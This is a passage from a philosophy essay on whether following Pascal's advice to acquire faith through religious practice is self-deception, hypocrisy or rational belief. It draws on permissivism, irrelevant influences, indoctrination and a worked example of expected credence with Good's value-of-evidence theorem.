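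Hope may also turn into belief by itself, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of "catching belief". Someone who thinks that only hope is justified has reason both to keep up the practice and to guard against its effects. The experiments on practice suggest that the danger is smaller than the encyclopedia implies, but Sally can't rule it out. Just as someone taking a hay-fever tablet that may make her drowsy can arrange beforehand not to drive, Sally could arrange beforehand to keep reading the critics of Christianity. Davis says in a note that people who follow Pascal's advice can keep an open mind about future evidence, but this is true only if they ignore his suggestion never to question religion's central claims.

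### James's defence of faith and his objection to Pascal

James is often grouped with Pascal because he thought that people may sometimes believe beyond their evidence, but only under certain conditions. The choice must be *forced*, meaning that there is no way to avoid choosing, and *live*, meaning that both answers strike the person as real possibilities. It must also be *momentous*, as when someone is offered what is probably their only chance to join an expedition to the North Pole. If such a choice cannot be settled on intellectual grounds, James says our "passional nature" (our hopes, fears and wishes) may and must decide it. He argues that leaving the question open is itself a passional decision and carries the same risk of missing the truth.

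Clifford would rather miss a truth than believe an error, whereas James would sometimes risk error to gain a truth. The philosopher Allen Wood objected that any rule restricting belief, including James's own, might cut people off from some truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that James meant particular kinds of truth that people can reach only by believing first. For example, a team succeeds because each member trusts the others to do their share, and a person who waits for proof that others like her makes few friends. If God shows himself only to people who are already willing to believe in him, those who follow Clifford's rule could never find out that he exists.

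These examples support acting more clearly than they support believing. A shy man can invite a colleague to lunch while thinking there is at most an even chance that she likes him. If she accepts, he gains evidence that she does, without having believed it beforehand. Sally could likewise make the first approach to God by praying, even if she thinks he may not exist. James's argument would support believing as well only if God required her to be convinced before he gave her any sign.

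James also dislikes Pascal's method. He thinks faith in masses and holy water, adopted after "such a mechanical calculation", would "lack the inner soul of faith's reality". He says that if he were God, he would take particular pleasure in denying such believers their reward. He adds that the choice is not live for anyone without some existing tendency to believe in masses and holy water. To show this to his Protestant audience, he imagines a letter from the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect, promising them infinite happiness if they acknowledge him. Pascal's arithmetic would apply to this offer, but they would feel no inclination to accept it.

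Davis replies that Pascal never called this the only way to faith, or the best. He wrote for people caught between belief and unbelief, as the first editors of the *Pensées* explained in a note, and he hoped that a calculated beginning would grow into something better. This is plausible for the later faith, since a man who visits a rich aunt in the hope of an inheritance may become fond of her. But his fondness would not make the early visits less mercenary, and if he had told her that he came for her company, he would have lied. Sally's motive may be just as selfish, but God would know why she had come, so she need not be deceiving him.

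Holyer (1982), in *Pascal on Belief and the Religious Life*, complains that James misrepresents the advice as a simple belief in the power of masses and holy water. The complaint is fair, because Sally doesn't have to think the water does anything. Pascal recommends it as part of a way of life that may change her. Holyer also suspects that James had deeper reasons for disliking the advice than those he stated, and that he saw it as a clear case in which basing belief on the will is "simply silly".

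The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a later passage, missed by many commentators, in which James calls Pascal's argument "a regular clincher". Holyer knows the passage but thinks it does little to answer the earlier criticism. The two remarks are easier to reconcile if they concern different readers. The wager is powerless for someone with no leaning towards Catholicism but may finally persuade someone who already has one. Davis's student Peter, who wanted to believe, might be such a person. James would let Peter's inclination settle a question that Peter finds open, but this falls short of telling him to work on his own mind until the question no longer seems open.

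### Admitting how the belief arose

Mackie calls the method self-deception. Jones's test for that is whether a person can acknowledge how she acquired a belief and still hold it. If Anna wants to believe that the earth is flat and succeeds by going to a hypnotist, she cannot say "I believe the earth is flat because a hypnotist made me" and go on believing it. If Beth wants the same belief and acquires it by joining the Flat Earth Society to look for whatever evidence it has, she can say that she believes it because of the evidence the society showed her.

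Jones holds that a person deceives herself if she knowingly puts herself in a position to form a belief by a process she could not later acknowledge and still keep the belief. Many ordinary beliefs come from habit, emotion or upbringing, but he does not count them all as self-deception, because the people who hold them did not set out to acquire them that way.

By this test, Sally is planning to deceive herself if she expects habit alone to convince her. She could not say "I believe in God because I got used to behaving as if I did" and continue to believe. Jones thinks Pascal's own plan passes, because the convert can credit God's grace for the belief. But when Sally decides to begin, she doesn't know whether grace exists, so she cannot be sure which plan she is following.

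The result also depends on how much of the story a person tells. If someone asked Clifford's shipowner why he thought his ship was safe, he would mention all the storms it had come through. He would have trouble keeping his belief if he added that he had stopped thinking about repairs because he didn't want to pay for them. Beth could tell the whole story and still pass. She might admit that she wanted to believe in a flat earth and that she read only the society's pamphlets, and still find them convincing. She would be hiding nothing from herself, even though she had not looked into the question fairly.

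### Elster's problem and Cook's creationist

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster argued that nobody can hold a belief while also believing that she holds it because she decided to. The philosopher David Pears similarly held that a person who manipulates her own beliefs must at some point lose sight of her motive. If they are right, Sally's plan can succeed only if she forgets or misremembers it. She would be choosing a false picture of her own past, and could not later give an honest answer to a friend who asked how she came to believe.

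Cook (1987), in *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception*, tries to refute this with Nick, the invented character on whom Sally is based. Nick is an ambitious biology student at a small fundamentalist college. He has always been a creationist and holds that scripture, taken literally, settles disputed questions. He realizes that creationists have poor prospects in biology. He considers hiding his views but does not want to live as a hypocrite, so he decides to believe in evolution.

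He plans this carefully. He knows that people tend to adjust their beliefs to fit their behaviour and adopt the opinions of people they admire, and that what they count as evidence depends partly on the theory they start from. He therefore goes to Harvard for his doctorate, expecting that his teachers' prestige and the daily need to use evolutionary theory will change his mind. Six years later he accepts the theory. He remembers the whole plan and smiles at the "benighted bumpkin" who had thought the evidence insufficient.

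Nick passes Jones's test because he has forgotten nothing and can admit everything without giving up his belief. According to Cook, this is possible because Nick's standards of evidence changed along with his belief. The younger Nick would have attributed the older Nick's views to social pressure and prestige, and the older Nick explains the younger one's views in much the same way. Each thinks the evidence supports only his own position.

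Elster could reply with the narrower claim that no one can hold a belief while thinking that only the decision to acquire it supports it. This would be close to Barbara Winters's claim, and Nick's case is not a counterexample. Nick remembers that he went to Harvard because of a decision, but he does not think that the decision is all that supports his belief. Cook is still right that people can remember setting out to acquire a belief, provided that they come to see good reasons for it along the way.

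Cook insists that the story does not depend on evolution being true. An evolutionary biologist with a strong enough motive could make himself a creationist by the same method and remember it all just as clearly. Suppose he takes a well-paid post at Nick's old college and, six years later, smiles at the arrogant Darwinist he used to be. He would pass Jones's test too, so if his decision was wrong, it must be for some reason other than self-deception. Clifford would say that both men were wrong to set out to believe something because it suited them, and that Nick was merely lucky that his new belief was true.

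Nick's decision is in one way worse than Sally's, because he sets out to believe what he thinks is false, but he also goes where he will meet the best evidence on the question. His motive has nothing to do with truth, yet a curious creationist who only wanted to know whether evolution happened might have applied to the same university. A biologist who only wanted to know that would not have moved to the fundamentalist college, as the biologist in the other case does.

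Cook prefers to see Nick as someone planning his own character. A person who thinks she would be better off if she enjoyed something can practise until she does, and learning to enjoy it is hard to separate from learning that it is enjoyable. That sounds right for olives or opera, because training a taste changes what a person enjoys. It doesn't carry over to Nick's belief, because six years at Harvard cannot change how species arose. Cook also mentions, with reservations, that the younger and older Nick might count as different selves, in which case nobody has deceived himself. That would be little comfort to the older Nick, because someone else would still have deceived him.

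### Practising openly or pretending

Nick wanted to avoid hypocrisy, but his plan involves much of it. In Cook's account, he constantly avows evolutionary assumptions in classes and exams before he believes them. An exam answer may not be hypocritical, since examiners usually ask what a theory implies, not whether the student accepts it. But if Nick lets his supervisors think he shares their view, he is living the double life he rejected, at least for the first few years.

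Sally would be in a similar position if the parish took her for a believer. *Reversing Pascal* (2024) argues that a secular life may be the safer wager, because a God who cares about morality might punish religious wrongdoers more severely than secular ones. According to the paper, turning to religion greatly increases the risks of deception, hypocrisy and self-deception. Those risks must depend on how a person practises, and Sally can avoid much of the hypocrisy by telling people why she is there.

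Davis draws the same distinction. He would not feel comfortable recommending Pascal's advice as a pretence, whether to fool other people or oneself. But he would encourage a sceptic who wanted to follow it openly, doing her best to behave as sincere Christians do and telling anyone who asks that she does not believe yet and hopes to learn how. In practice this might mean telling the priest at the start and staying silent during the creed, which begins "I believe".

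Another defence treats the practice as a trial. A thesis titled *Pascal's wager* argues that the remedy should not offend anyone morally, because it is only an experiment to see whether faith will arise. The philosopher H. H. Price, whom Holyer cites, likewise recommended taking on the role of a believer to experiment with being a different sort of person. Such an experiment is not dishonest if Sally is clear about what it tests. If she comes to believe, she will have learned that a year of masses can make someone like her believe, but she will not yet have learned whether God exists.

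Being open about not believing might make the practice less effective. Davis cites cognitive dissonance in support of Pascal, noting that people do not like to think of themselves as liars. A woman who has told her parish that she doesn't believe isn't lying by attending, so she lacks this motive to start believing. She might still be convinced by hearing the sermons and growing fond of the people. But friends who knew why she came could ask what had changed her mind, and she would have to give a better reason than habit.

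## Whether a belief acquired through practice can be rational

Suppose that Sally goes to mass for a year for the sake of a reward, and comes to believe in God. Her motive does not settle whether her belief is *epistemically rational*, meaning that it is a reasonable response to her evidence. Her belief could still be rational, just as a man who picks up a newspaper only to avoid talking to the passenger beside him can have an excellent reason to believe what he reads about the election.

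### Garber's two objections

In *What Happens after Pascal's Wager* (2009), Garber raised two objections to this, which Warman and Efird quote and try to answer. One is that the regimen is *non-cognitive*, because it changes Sally's belief through holy water and masses, without any education, study or training of the senses. Warman and Efird compare this to a pill that makes people believe something. If Sally's evidence justified only suspending judgment before she took the pill, and the pill gives her no new evidence, her new belief goes beyond her evidence.

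Garber's other objection is that the belief is contingent, because a different regimen would have given Sally a different faith. She could have studied the Talmud and kept kosher, prayed in a mosque and visited Mecca, or joined a coven. Garber sees every reason to think that those beliefs would be as rational as a Catholic's. Warman and Efird imagine a convert who receives a catalogue from a firm called Make-U-Believe and finds her own regimen listed among others. She may still find Catholicism convincing, but she now knows that the firm's other customers feel the same about their own religions.

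These objections need separate answers. The comparison with a pill would be just as troubling if Catholicism were the only religion. Replacing every regimen in the catalogue with lectures and books would not make the catalogue any less troubling.

### What a year of masses changes

In reply to the first objection, Warman and Efird argue that a non-cognitive cause can change a belief by changing what the belief ought to depend on. For example, a toothache might send a woman to a dentist's waiting room, where she reads an article about whales. Although the toothache is not evidence about whales, the article is, and what she learns from it is no less reasonable because a toothache led her to read it. In the same way, joining a parish can change Sally's evidence and her epistemic standards. They argue that if she then applies her standards correctly to her evidence, her belief may be rational.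 It would be irrational if the practice had made her break her own standards, but they see no reason to assume that it did.

This reply works well for new evidence. If the priest shows Sally a historical document she hadn't known about, she should take it into account, whatever brought her to him. But Warman and Efird think that a change of standards could be enough without new evidence. They support this with the peanut example, in which neither Ainsley's early caution about the cookies nor his later belief that they were safe seems unreasonable.

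However, Ainsley never becomes more confident about the cookies. If he thought at first that they were 80 percent likely to contain no peanuts, he still thinks so at the end, but he no longer requires a higher probability before believing it. In the same way, if Sally began with a credence of 0.6 that God exists, she would end with the same credence and a lower requirement for belief. Most converts are surer than that. If Sally's credence has risen to 0.95, a lower requirement cannot explain the increase, so she must have acquired new evidence or begun to weigh the old evidence differently. Warman and Efird say that a community can change how its members weigh evidence, but the peanut example does not show that this kind of change is rational.

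Lowering the requirement would not help if Sally's evidence were exactly balanced. A standard low enough to let her believe in God at a credence of 0.5 would also let her believe that there is no God. Warman and Efird therefore assume, for this part of their argument, that the evidence she shares with the parish slightly favours God's existence.

### Whether one body of evidence allows two answers

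The *uniqueness thesis* is the view that any body of evidence permits only one rational attitude toward a given proposition. *Permissivism* is the view that some evidence permits more than one. If permissivism is true, Sally's old agnosticism and her new faith could both be rational responses to the same evidence, because she had different standards at different times. This is Warman and Efird's main answer to the objection from contingency.

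Gideon Rosen supports permissivism by pointing to paleontologists who study the same evidence but disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, apparently without any of them being irrational. Alvin Goldman responds that people who disagree rarely share *all* their evidence. Jurors hear the same testimony, for example, but their different experiences may affect what they should make of it. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, replies that this cannot explain every case. Paleontologists get most of their evidence about dinosaurs from books and papers that they can all read. If knowing the layout of grocery stores in Ohio also counted as evidence about dinosaurs, it would be hard to say that a paleontologist has more evidence about them than a philosopher who shops there.

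Schoenfield also argues that the uniqueness thesis requires implausible precision. If it is true, there is an exact number of black ravens someone must see before she can rationally believe that all ravens are black. It is hard to see how being rational could enable her to recognize that the number is, say, 28.

The raven example makes it plausible that rational people can differ a little, but it is a stronger claim that the same evidence could support both theism and atheism. Warman and Efird report an argument by Sophie Horowitz that moderate permissivism, which allows only a narrow range of attitudes, is the hardest position to defend. People who accept uniqueness can say that rationality is valuable because it leads to accurate beliefs. Extreme permissivists can say that it is valuable because rational people live up to their own standards. Horowitz argues that moderates can't give either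 explanation.

Horowitz and Sinan Dogramaci defend uniqueness by asking why people judge one another's beliefs as rational or irrational. If the same standards apply to everyone, one person can investigate a question on behalf of others, who can trust that they would have reached the same conclusion. If permissivism is true, the others often can't trust that. Suppose Sally tells her brother that she has studied the evidence carefully and now believes in God. He might accept that she is rational and still not know what he would have concluded from the same evidence.

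*A Permissivist Defense of Pascal's Wager* suggests that Pascal arguably had a permissive case in mind, in which the evidence is balanced between Christianity and atheism and nothing else is a serious option. But balanced evidence does not necessarily permit two beliefs. The evidence about a fair coin is balanced between heads and tails, and the only rational response is to have no opinion about how it will land. Sally's case is permissive only if two reasonable ways of weighing her evidence lead to different conclusions. Warman and Efird build something like this into the story by having Sally think that her evidence is open to two viable interpretations.

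If uniqueness is true, a change of standards can affect what Sally believes but not whether her evidence supports it. Warman and Efird reply that we can't assume her new belief is irrational, because her agnosticism may have been irrational instead. Perhaps her evidence for God was conclusive all along, and her time in the parish rid her of an unreasonable doubt.

They do not press this point, and it offers Sally little reassurance. If her evidence was *not* conclusive, the same year of masses would have led her from a rational attitude to an irrational one. To find out which had happened, she would have to return to the arguments about God's existence, which she could not settle before she joined.

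### A defence that fits any community

Warman and Efird's argument does not depend on what the parish teaches. A newcomer to a coven could also adopt its standards, apply them correctly and claim that permissivism allows both her old view and her new one. So could Beth, who joined the Flat Earth Society, and the biologist who made himself a creationist. Because the defence applies equally to all of them, it seems to give little support to Sally's belief.

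Warman and Efird can answer part of this. They claim only that beliefs acquired through a regimen are sometimes rational, and they doubt that joining a community could make anyone believe that 2 + 2 = 5. But this doubt is about whether the method would work. If it did, they would need a further reason to call the resulting belief irrational.

On Schoenfield's version of permissivism, there are limits on which standards are rational. Flat-earthers who dismiss every photograph from space as a fake may well fall outside those limits. But someone also has to show that the parish's standards fall within them, which is part of what believers and their critics disagree about. Schoenfield acknowledges that she assumes without argument that belief in God is a permissive case.

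Even so, Warman and Efird are right that "You only believe that because you joined" is not enough to discredit a belief. In their example, a woman knows that the Secret Ballot Act dates from 1872 only because she took a course on British parliamentary democracy. She would not have this belief if she had taken a different course, but that gives her no reason to doubt it. To show that Sally's belief is irrational, a critic would have to find something wrong with her evidence, her standards or the way she applied them.

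If the critic finds nothing wrong, Sally's belief is rational, but she may learn little from this about whether it is true. Suppose the parish, the mosque and the coven all produce rational believers. Their doctrines contradict one another, so many of these rational beliefs must be false. Someone who wanted to learn the truth could not choose a community just by asking whether it would make her beliefs rational.

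Permissivism also requires tolerance. Schoenfield points out that people can use it to defend their own contested beliefs only if they recognize the alternatives as equally rational. Sally would have to recognize her brother's atheism as equally rational, which would be difficult if she also accepted Pascal's claim that people turn away from Christianity out of greed and malice.

### Oxford, Harvard and the parish

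In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. There he came to accept the distinction between *analytic* truths, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", which are true because of what the words mean, and *synthetic* truths, which also depend on how the world is. He later realized that philosophers of his generation tended to accept this distinction if they had studied at Oxford and reject it if they had studied at Harvard, although both groups knew the same arguments. His choice of university was an *irrelevant influence*, a cause of his belief that had no bearing on whether it was true.

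Ronald Dworkin thought that people in Cohen's position could simply count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to the right answer. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, disagrees. If a woman learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, she should doubt it, even though the hypnosis is not evidence about Maine. The harder problem is to explain why some irrelevant influences should worry people when nearly every belief has some.

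Schoenfield compares two principles about when a person who sets aside her reasoning on a question, and considers how likely she was to reason well about it, might have grounds to lose confidence. The first requires a significant chance that she would end up with an *irrational* belief, and the second a significant chance that she would end up with a *false* one. Schoenfield accepts only the first. Against the second, she imagines a perfectly rational man who considers the arguments about God alone in a cave and comes to believe. No community has influenced him, but he knows that someone equally rational could have reached the opposite conclusion. If he sets his own reasoning aside, he has no grounds for thinking that his belief is the true one. Under the second principle, he would therefore have to give it up, as would everyone else in a permissive case, so a permissivist has to reject that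 principle.

According to the principle Schoenfield accepts, someone who grew up in a religious community can keep her faith after learning where it came from, provided that faith and atheism were both rational options. But Schoenfield is less confident about beliefs people acquire as adults. Childhood beliefs shape much of what a person goes on to think, so they are likely to fit with the rest of her views. A belief she picks up in graduate school may conflict with her existing standards without her noticing. Sally, who converted as an adult, may be violating standards she still holds if she wants two independent sources for a surprising news story but accepts a miraculous healing on one friend's word.

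Schoenfield's view also has an awkward consequence for Sally's plan. Roger White asks why a permissivist should bother to examine the evidence if she could take a pill that gave her one of the two rational beliefs at random. Schoenfield answers that people regard their present standards as a better guide to the truth than the alternatives, so anyone who cares about the truth should refuse a pill that would change those standards. But someone whom the pill has already given a new set of rational standards can trust them, so Schoenfield's advice is "don't take the pill, but if you do, don't worry about having taken it." Sally, then, should not join the parish to change her standards if she wants to know whether God exists, but the belief she ends up with may still be rational.

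Vavova thinks the later Sally may have more to worry about. She describes an experiment in which people watch a short video and then read data about pet therapy for elderly patients. One participant finds the evidence for it overwhelming and buys a puppy for her grandmother. At home, she finds an email saying that half the participants saw hidden cues that made them misread the data, and that the experimenters cannot tell her which group she was in. She can't reassure herself by replying that pet therapy obviously works, because the cues may have distorted her judgment about pet therapy.

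From cases like this, Vavova derives the *Good Independent Reason Principle*: to the extent that a person has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about something, she should revise her confidence in it as far as she can. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the belief in question or on her arguments for it. The principle does not require her to prove that she is reliable, which would lead to doubt about almost everything. It applies only when she has some positive reason to suspect an error, beyond the mere possibility of one.

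Vavova thinks that Cohen probably did have such a reason. He considered the two universities equally good at teaching philosophy, and picked Oxford because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. But their students came away with opposite views. If there is a fact about who was right, one university was leading its students into error, and Cohen had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He would have had less to worry about if he had known, for example, that Harvard's leading philosopher was so charismatic that students adopted his opinions uncritically, while Oxford's was dull.

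Warman and Efird cite Vavova to support their view that Sally has no special reason to worry without further evidence. But Sally seems to have such evidence. She chose a parish because Pascal's argument persuaded her and there was one at the end of her street, and neither fact is evidence that Catholics are better than Muslims or atheists at finding out the truth about God. Like Cohen, she can see that other communities lead people to incompatible conclusions. She also knew that the practice was supposed to make her believe, so she does not need an email from the experimenters to learn this.

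Vavova's principle requires Sally to lower her confidence in her beliefs about God only to the extent that she has reason to suspect a mistake, and she can still use what she has learned. If the priest showed her a document that would have impressed her before she joined, her original standards give her a reason to take it seriously. An argument that she found weak then but finds powerful now is harder to rely on, unless she can say what she had misunderstood.

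This exercise requires some beliefs that the parish has not changed. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose every other belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he sets that belief aside, he has nothing left to help him judge whether he was mistaken, so Vavova's principle does not require him to revise it. For similar reasons, the principle would require less of Sally if her faith came to support everything else she thought. This result is uncomfortable because a convert who has lost every independent way of checking her belief is no better placed to know whether it is true.

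Learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief may also cause worry without justifying giving up the belief. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases". Sally could be in one if she had learned a good deal at the parish but could not tell how much of her new confidence came from what she had learned.

### Communities that indoctrinate

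The parish and the coven have looked much alike so far. DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, offer a way to distinguish communities by how they teach. They imagine Ernest, a minister in 1880s New York who preaches against votes for women. His seminary teachers had rebuked him for an earlier interest in women's rights. His radical aunt tells him that he opposes women's suffrage only because of how he was raised. She is pointing out that he could have grown up elsewhere, but DiPaolo and Simpson think such a challenge can also suggest that a person's teachers bypassed or damaged his ability to question what they taught.

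One account lists five practices typical of indoctrination. Teachers discourage doubts and critical questions, treat acceptance of a doctrine as loyalty to the group, and encourage students to trust people who agree with it and distrust people who don't. They also train students to feel proud of believing the doctrine and ashamed of rejecting it, and they repeat it far more often than learning it requires. A community can do these things to varying degrees, and without meaning to indoctrinate anyone.

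DiPaolo and Simpson argue that indoctrination, as it actually occurs, is *anti-reliable*, meaning it produces more false beliefs than true ones. It is most common in closed religious and political communities, whose doctrines conflict with one another, so even someone who accepts one of these doctrines should think that indoctrination usually leads people to the wrong one. Learning that one has been indoctrinated is like learning that a surprising headline came from a satirical newspaper. It is a reason to be less confident in the belief, not just to ignore its source.

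This may overstate the problem, since communities with conflicting doctrines can also teach many of the same truths, such as that cruelty is wrong. But DiPaolo and Simpson say most of their argument would still hold if indoctrination were merely unreliable. A person who learned that her confidence came from an unreliable method would still have to lower that confidence, though perhaps by less.

By these standards, Pascal's practice could amount to indoctrination if Sally followed it the way Davis suggests. She would hear the same doctrines every week and never question the central ones. Having volunteered would make little difference, because DiPaolo and Simpson define indoctrination mainly by its methods. But a parish could lend her books by atheists, answer her questions patiently and stay friends with people who leave. If Sally came to believe there, she would have less reason to suspect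 that her teachers had stopped her from noticing a mistake.

### Evidence that only practice makes available

Garber called the regimen non-cognitive, contrasting it with study and with training of the senses. But perhaps practice also trains the senses, or something like them. If so, Sally's year at the parish may have given her evidence that she could not have gotten by reading about religion at home.

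The British philosopher John Cottingham argues in *The Spiritual Dimension* (2005) that practice comes before belief in religious life, and that people may have to change morally and spiritually before they can recognize some religious truths. If so, a detached observer could miss the evidence because of her detachment, just as someone who listens to a string quartet only to count the wrong notes may miss what is moving about it. This view is more plausible than the idea that holy water produces belief by itself, and it fits Pascal's claim that attachment to worldly things keeps people from seeing the truth.

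People do learn to perceive things through practice. A medical student looking at her first chest X-rays sees little more than ribs and grey patches. For months she sits beside a radiologist who points out shadows she can barely make out, and she has to take much of what the radiologist says on trust. Eventually she can see a small tumour that an untrained person cannot see even when she points to it. She could not have gained this ability without both the practice and the trust.

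Her brother can find out whether she has learned anything without having the same training. He can wait for the biopsy results and count how often she was right. If she sees tumours in healthy lungs, her teachers can use the results to spot the mistake and correct her. The student has good reason to trust her trained eye because other methods confirm what she sees. Her feeling of seeing clearly would not be enough, since she could have the same feeling if her teachers had trained her to see tumours that weren't there.

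Wine tasting is harder to check. An outsider can pour the same wine into two unmarked glasses and see whether an expert describes both in the same way. He can check the label if she says that the wine comes from Burgundy, but not if she says that it is better than the one before it. For that claim, he can only find out whether she is consistent and whether other experts independently agree with her. Consistency and agreement would be evidence that the experts are responding to something in the wine, although they might have learned the same preference from the same teachers.

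Religious experience is even harder to verify. The month of imaginative prayer in Luhrmann's trial clearly changed what people experienced, but the trial had no independent test, comparable to a biopsy, to show whether the guidance they reported came from God. Outsiders can check some claims, such as when someone says God told her a fact she had no other way of knowing. They can also check whether people who pray separately about the same question receive the same answer, though a shared background might explain any agreement.

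William Alston, who denied that people can believe at will, thought such comparisons set an unfair standard. In *Perceiving God* (1991), he points out that people can't prove their ordinary senses are reliable without relying on those senses. Someone who checks her eyesight by touching what she sees is trusting her sense of touch, and she will use her eyes to read the results of any laboratory test. Since people reasonably trust their senses anyway, Alston argues that they can also reasonably trust an established religious practice, unless they have sufficient reason to think it unreliable. Christian practice has its own ways of rejecting mistakes, such as comparing what someone claims to have learned from God with scripture and tradition, and looking at how the experience has affected her life.

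Alston is right that nobody can justify every source of belief by appealing to another. But the senses have advantages that religious experience lacks. Nearly everyone has to rely on them, people in different cultures agree about most of what they see, and someone who misjudges the depth of a river can discover the mistake by wading in. Religious practices lead people to incompatible conclusions, and people in each tradition correct mistakes partly by its own doctrines. A Christian and a Muslim may both take care to reject false messages and still disagree about whether Jesus was divine.

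Alston regarded this diversity as the most serious difficulty for his view. He thought it weakens the justification for Christian belief without destroying it, and that a Christian can still rationally continue in her own practice. This defence is more helpful to someone who already has a faith than to someone deciding whether to acquire one. Sally started without any religious practice to rely on, and Alston's argument would have given her equally good grounds for trusting the practice of another established religion.

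A trained judgment can be right even if outsiders cannot check it. A woman who was alone when she saw a rare bird may know what she saw, though nobody can confirm it. But she learned to recognize birds in cases where other people could correct her. If members of a practice can never be corrected in this way on its central question, they can't tell from their experiences alone whether they have learned to perceive something or to imagine it. They may treat those experiences as some evidence, but they should give them less weight than a radiologist gives to an X-ray. Long practice alone gives outsiders little reason to defer to practitioners.

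Pascal's promise that the practice would improve the unbeliever's character is easier to check. Sally's brother could judge whether she had become more honest and humble without attending mass himself. If she had, he would have reason to think Pascal understood what religious practice does to people. He would still have to ask whether the practice could have had the same effect if God did not exist.

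## How to tell an inquiry from an exercise in self-persuasion

Someone who wants to learn about giraffes can go to Kenya and watch them. Jones gives this as an innocent example of putting oneself in a position to form beliefs, and says people do the same when they go to university. The traveller knows that she will come home with new beliefs about giraffes, but not which ones. Beth, by contrast, had already chosen to acquire the belief that the earth is flat when she joined the Flat Earth Society.

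The society may have some evidence to show Beth. The horizon does look flat from a beach, and a pamphlet could list a hundred such observations, all of them true. So finding evidence does not show that she looked into the question fairly. Her search could still be a *biased inquiry*, an investigation arranged so that it tends to raise confidence in a chosen answer whether or not that answer is true.

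Motive is also an unreliable test. Nick went to Harvard to acquire a particular belief and encountered the best evidence on the question, while a curious traveller to Kenya might hire a guide who shows her only what he wants her to see. A better test is to compare how confident a person is now with how confident she can expect to be afterwards.

### The average-credence test

Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.2 that solvent from an old factory has reached her town's wells. A campaign group offers a course on the subject. If there is solvent in the wells, there is a 0.8 chance that she will leave the course thinking it made a good case. If the wells are clean, the chance is still 0.3, because the lecturers speak well and a few of the test results look alarming.

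We can work out how confident she should be afterwards by imagining 1,000 towns like hers, each with its own Nora. Her credence is 0.2, so 200 of the towns have solvent in their wells.

| | Towns with solvent | Towns with clean wells | Share with solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The course convinces her | 160 | 240 | 0.40 |
| The course does not convince her | 40 | 560 | 0.07 |

If the course convinces Nora, her credence should rise to 0.4. That may be much lower than she feels it should be, but she started out doubtful, and the course also convinces 240 people whose wells are clean. If it doesn't convince her, her credence should fall to about 0.07. Before the course begins, she has a 0.4 chance of being convinced and a 0.6 chance of not being convinced, so her average credence afterwards will be 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.067 = 0.2, the same as her credence before the course.

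Other numbers would give the same result, because the course doesn't change which wells contain solvent. Of the 1,000 Noras, 200 live in towns with solvent no matter how the course divides them. So someone who will respond correctly to evidence can't expect, on average, to end up more confident than she began. If Nora expected the course to give her good reasons to believe in the solvent, she would already have a reason to be more confident.

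The rule is about averages, so a rise can be much more likely than a fall. Suppose the course convinced 99 percent of people in towns with solvent and 90 percent in towns without. Almost everyone would leave convinced, but their credence should rise only from 0.20 to 0.22, while the few it failed to convince should lower theirs to 0.02. Being convinced by a course that convinces nearly everyone is weak evidence, though the course isn't necessarily biased.

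Now suppose the lecturers are so good that they convince 80 percent of people whether or not there is solvent in the wells. Nora then learns nothing about the water from her reaction to the course, and her credence should stay at 0.2. But if she doesn't know this, and updates as she would have after the first course, she has a 0.8 chance of ending at 0.4 and a 0.2 chance of ending at about 0.07. Her average credence rises to about 0.33 without any evidence. She wrongly assumes that the lecturers would have been less likely to convince her if the wells were clean.

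Whether Pascal's practice passes this test depends on what produces belief. On Jones's account, God's grace finally convinces the convert, and there is no grace unless God exists. Suppose that a year of masses would convert one agnostic in ten if God exists and one in fifty if he doesn't. If Sally starts with a credence of 0.5 and comes to believe, her credence should rise to about 0.83. If she doesn't, it should fall slightly, to about 0.48. But if habit would convert just as many people in a world without God, neither result should change her credence. A convert who treats her conversion as evidence that God exists must also accept that a failure to convert would have been at least slight evidence against it.

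### What free evidence is worth

A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good supports, up to a point, the idea that Nora has nothing to lose by attending because she can always ignore what she hears. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent person always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds another early version in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

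Suppose Nora can buy a water filter. She gains 3 by buying it if there is solvent in the wells and loses 1 if there isn't. If her credence that there is solvent is 0.2, the expected value of buying is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so she does better to keep her money. The filter becomes worth buying once her credence passes 0.25.

If all 1,000 Noras take the first course, the 400 it convinces will buy filters. Of these, 160 gain 3 each and 240 lose 1 each, for a total gain of 240, or an average of 0.24 per Nora. If they take the second course and misjudge it, 800 will buy filters. Again 160 gain 3 each, but 640 lose 1 each. Although the second course is free to attend, it leads to a total loss of 160, or an average of 0.16 per Nora.

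This doesn't contradict Good, because his theorem applies only to people who update correctly. If Nora had known that the second course convinced everyone equally often, she would have stayed at 0.2, bought nothing and lost nothing. So "come and see, it can't hurt" is sound advice for someone who will weigh what she sees correctly, but it may be bad advice for anyone else.

The theorem also requires the evidence to be free, and a year of masses takes a great deal of time. The person must learn something for certain and update by *conditionalization*, which means adopting the credence she previously gave the claim on the supposition that what she has learned is true. Graves states the result this way in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* and extends it to uncertain evidence. But *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the result does not carry over to people with imprecise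 credences, such as someone who can say only that the chance of solvent is between 0.1 and 0.4.

Some philosophers doubt the theorem more generally. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false" and questions the proof's assumptions. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false, and that the right advice is to make your actions depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that. The first course meets this condition because it makes Nora more likely to buy a filter if she needs one. The second does not, because whether she then buys one depends on how she reacts to the lecturers, not on the water.

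### Biasing an inquiry on purpose

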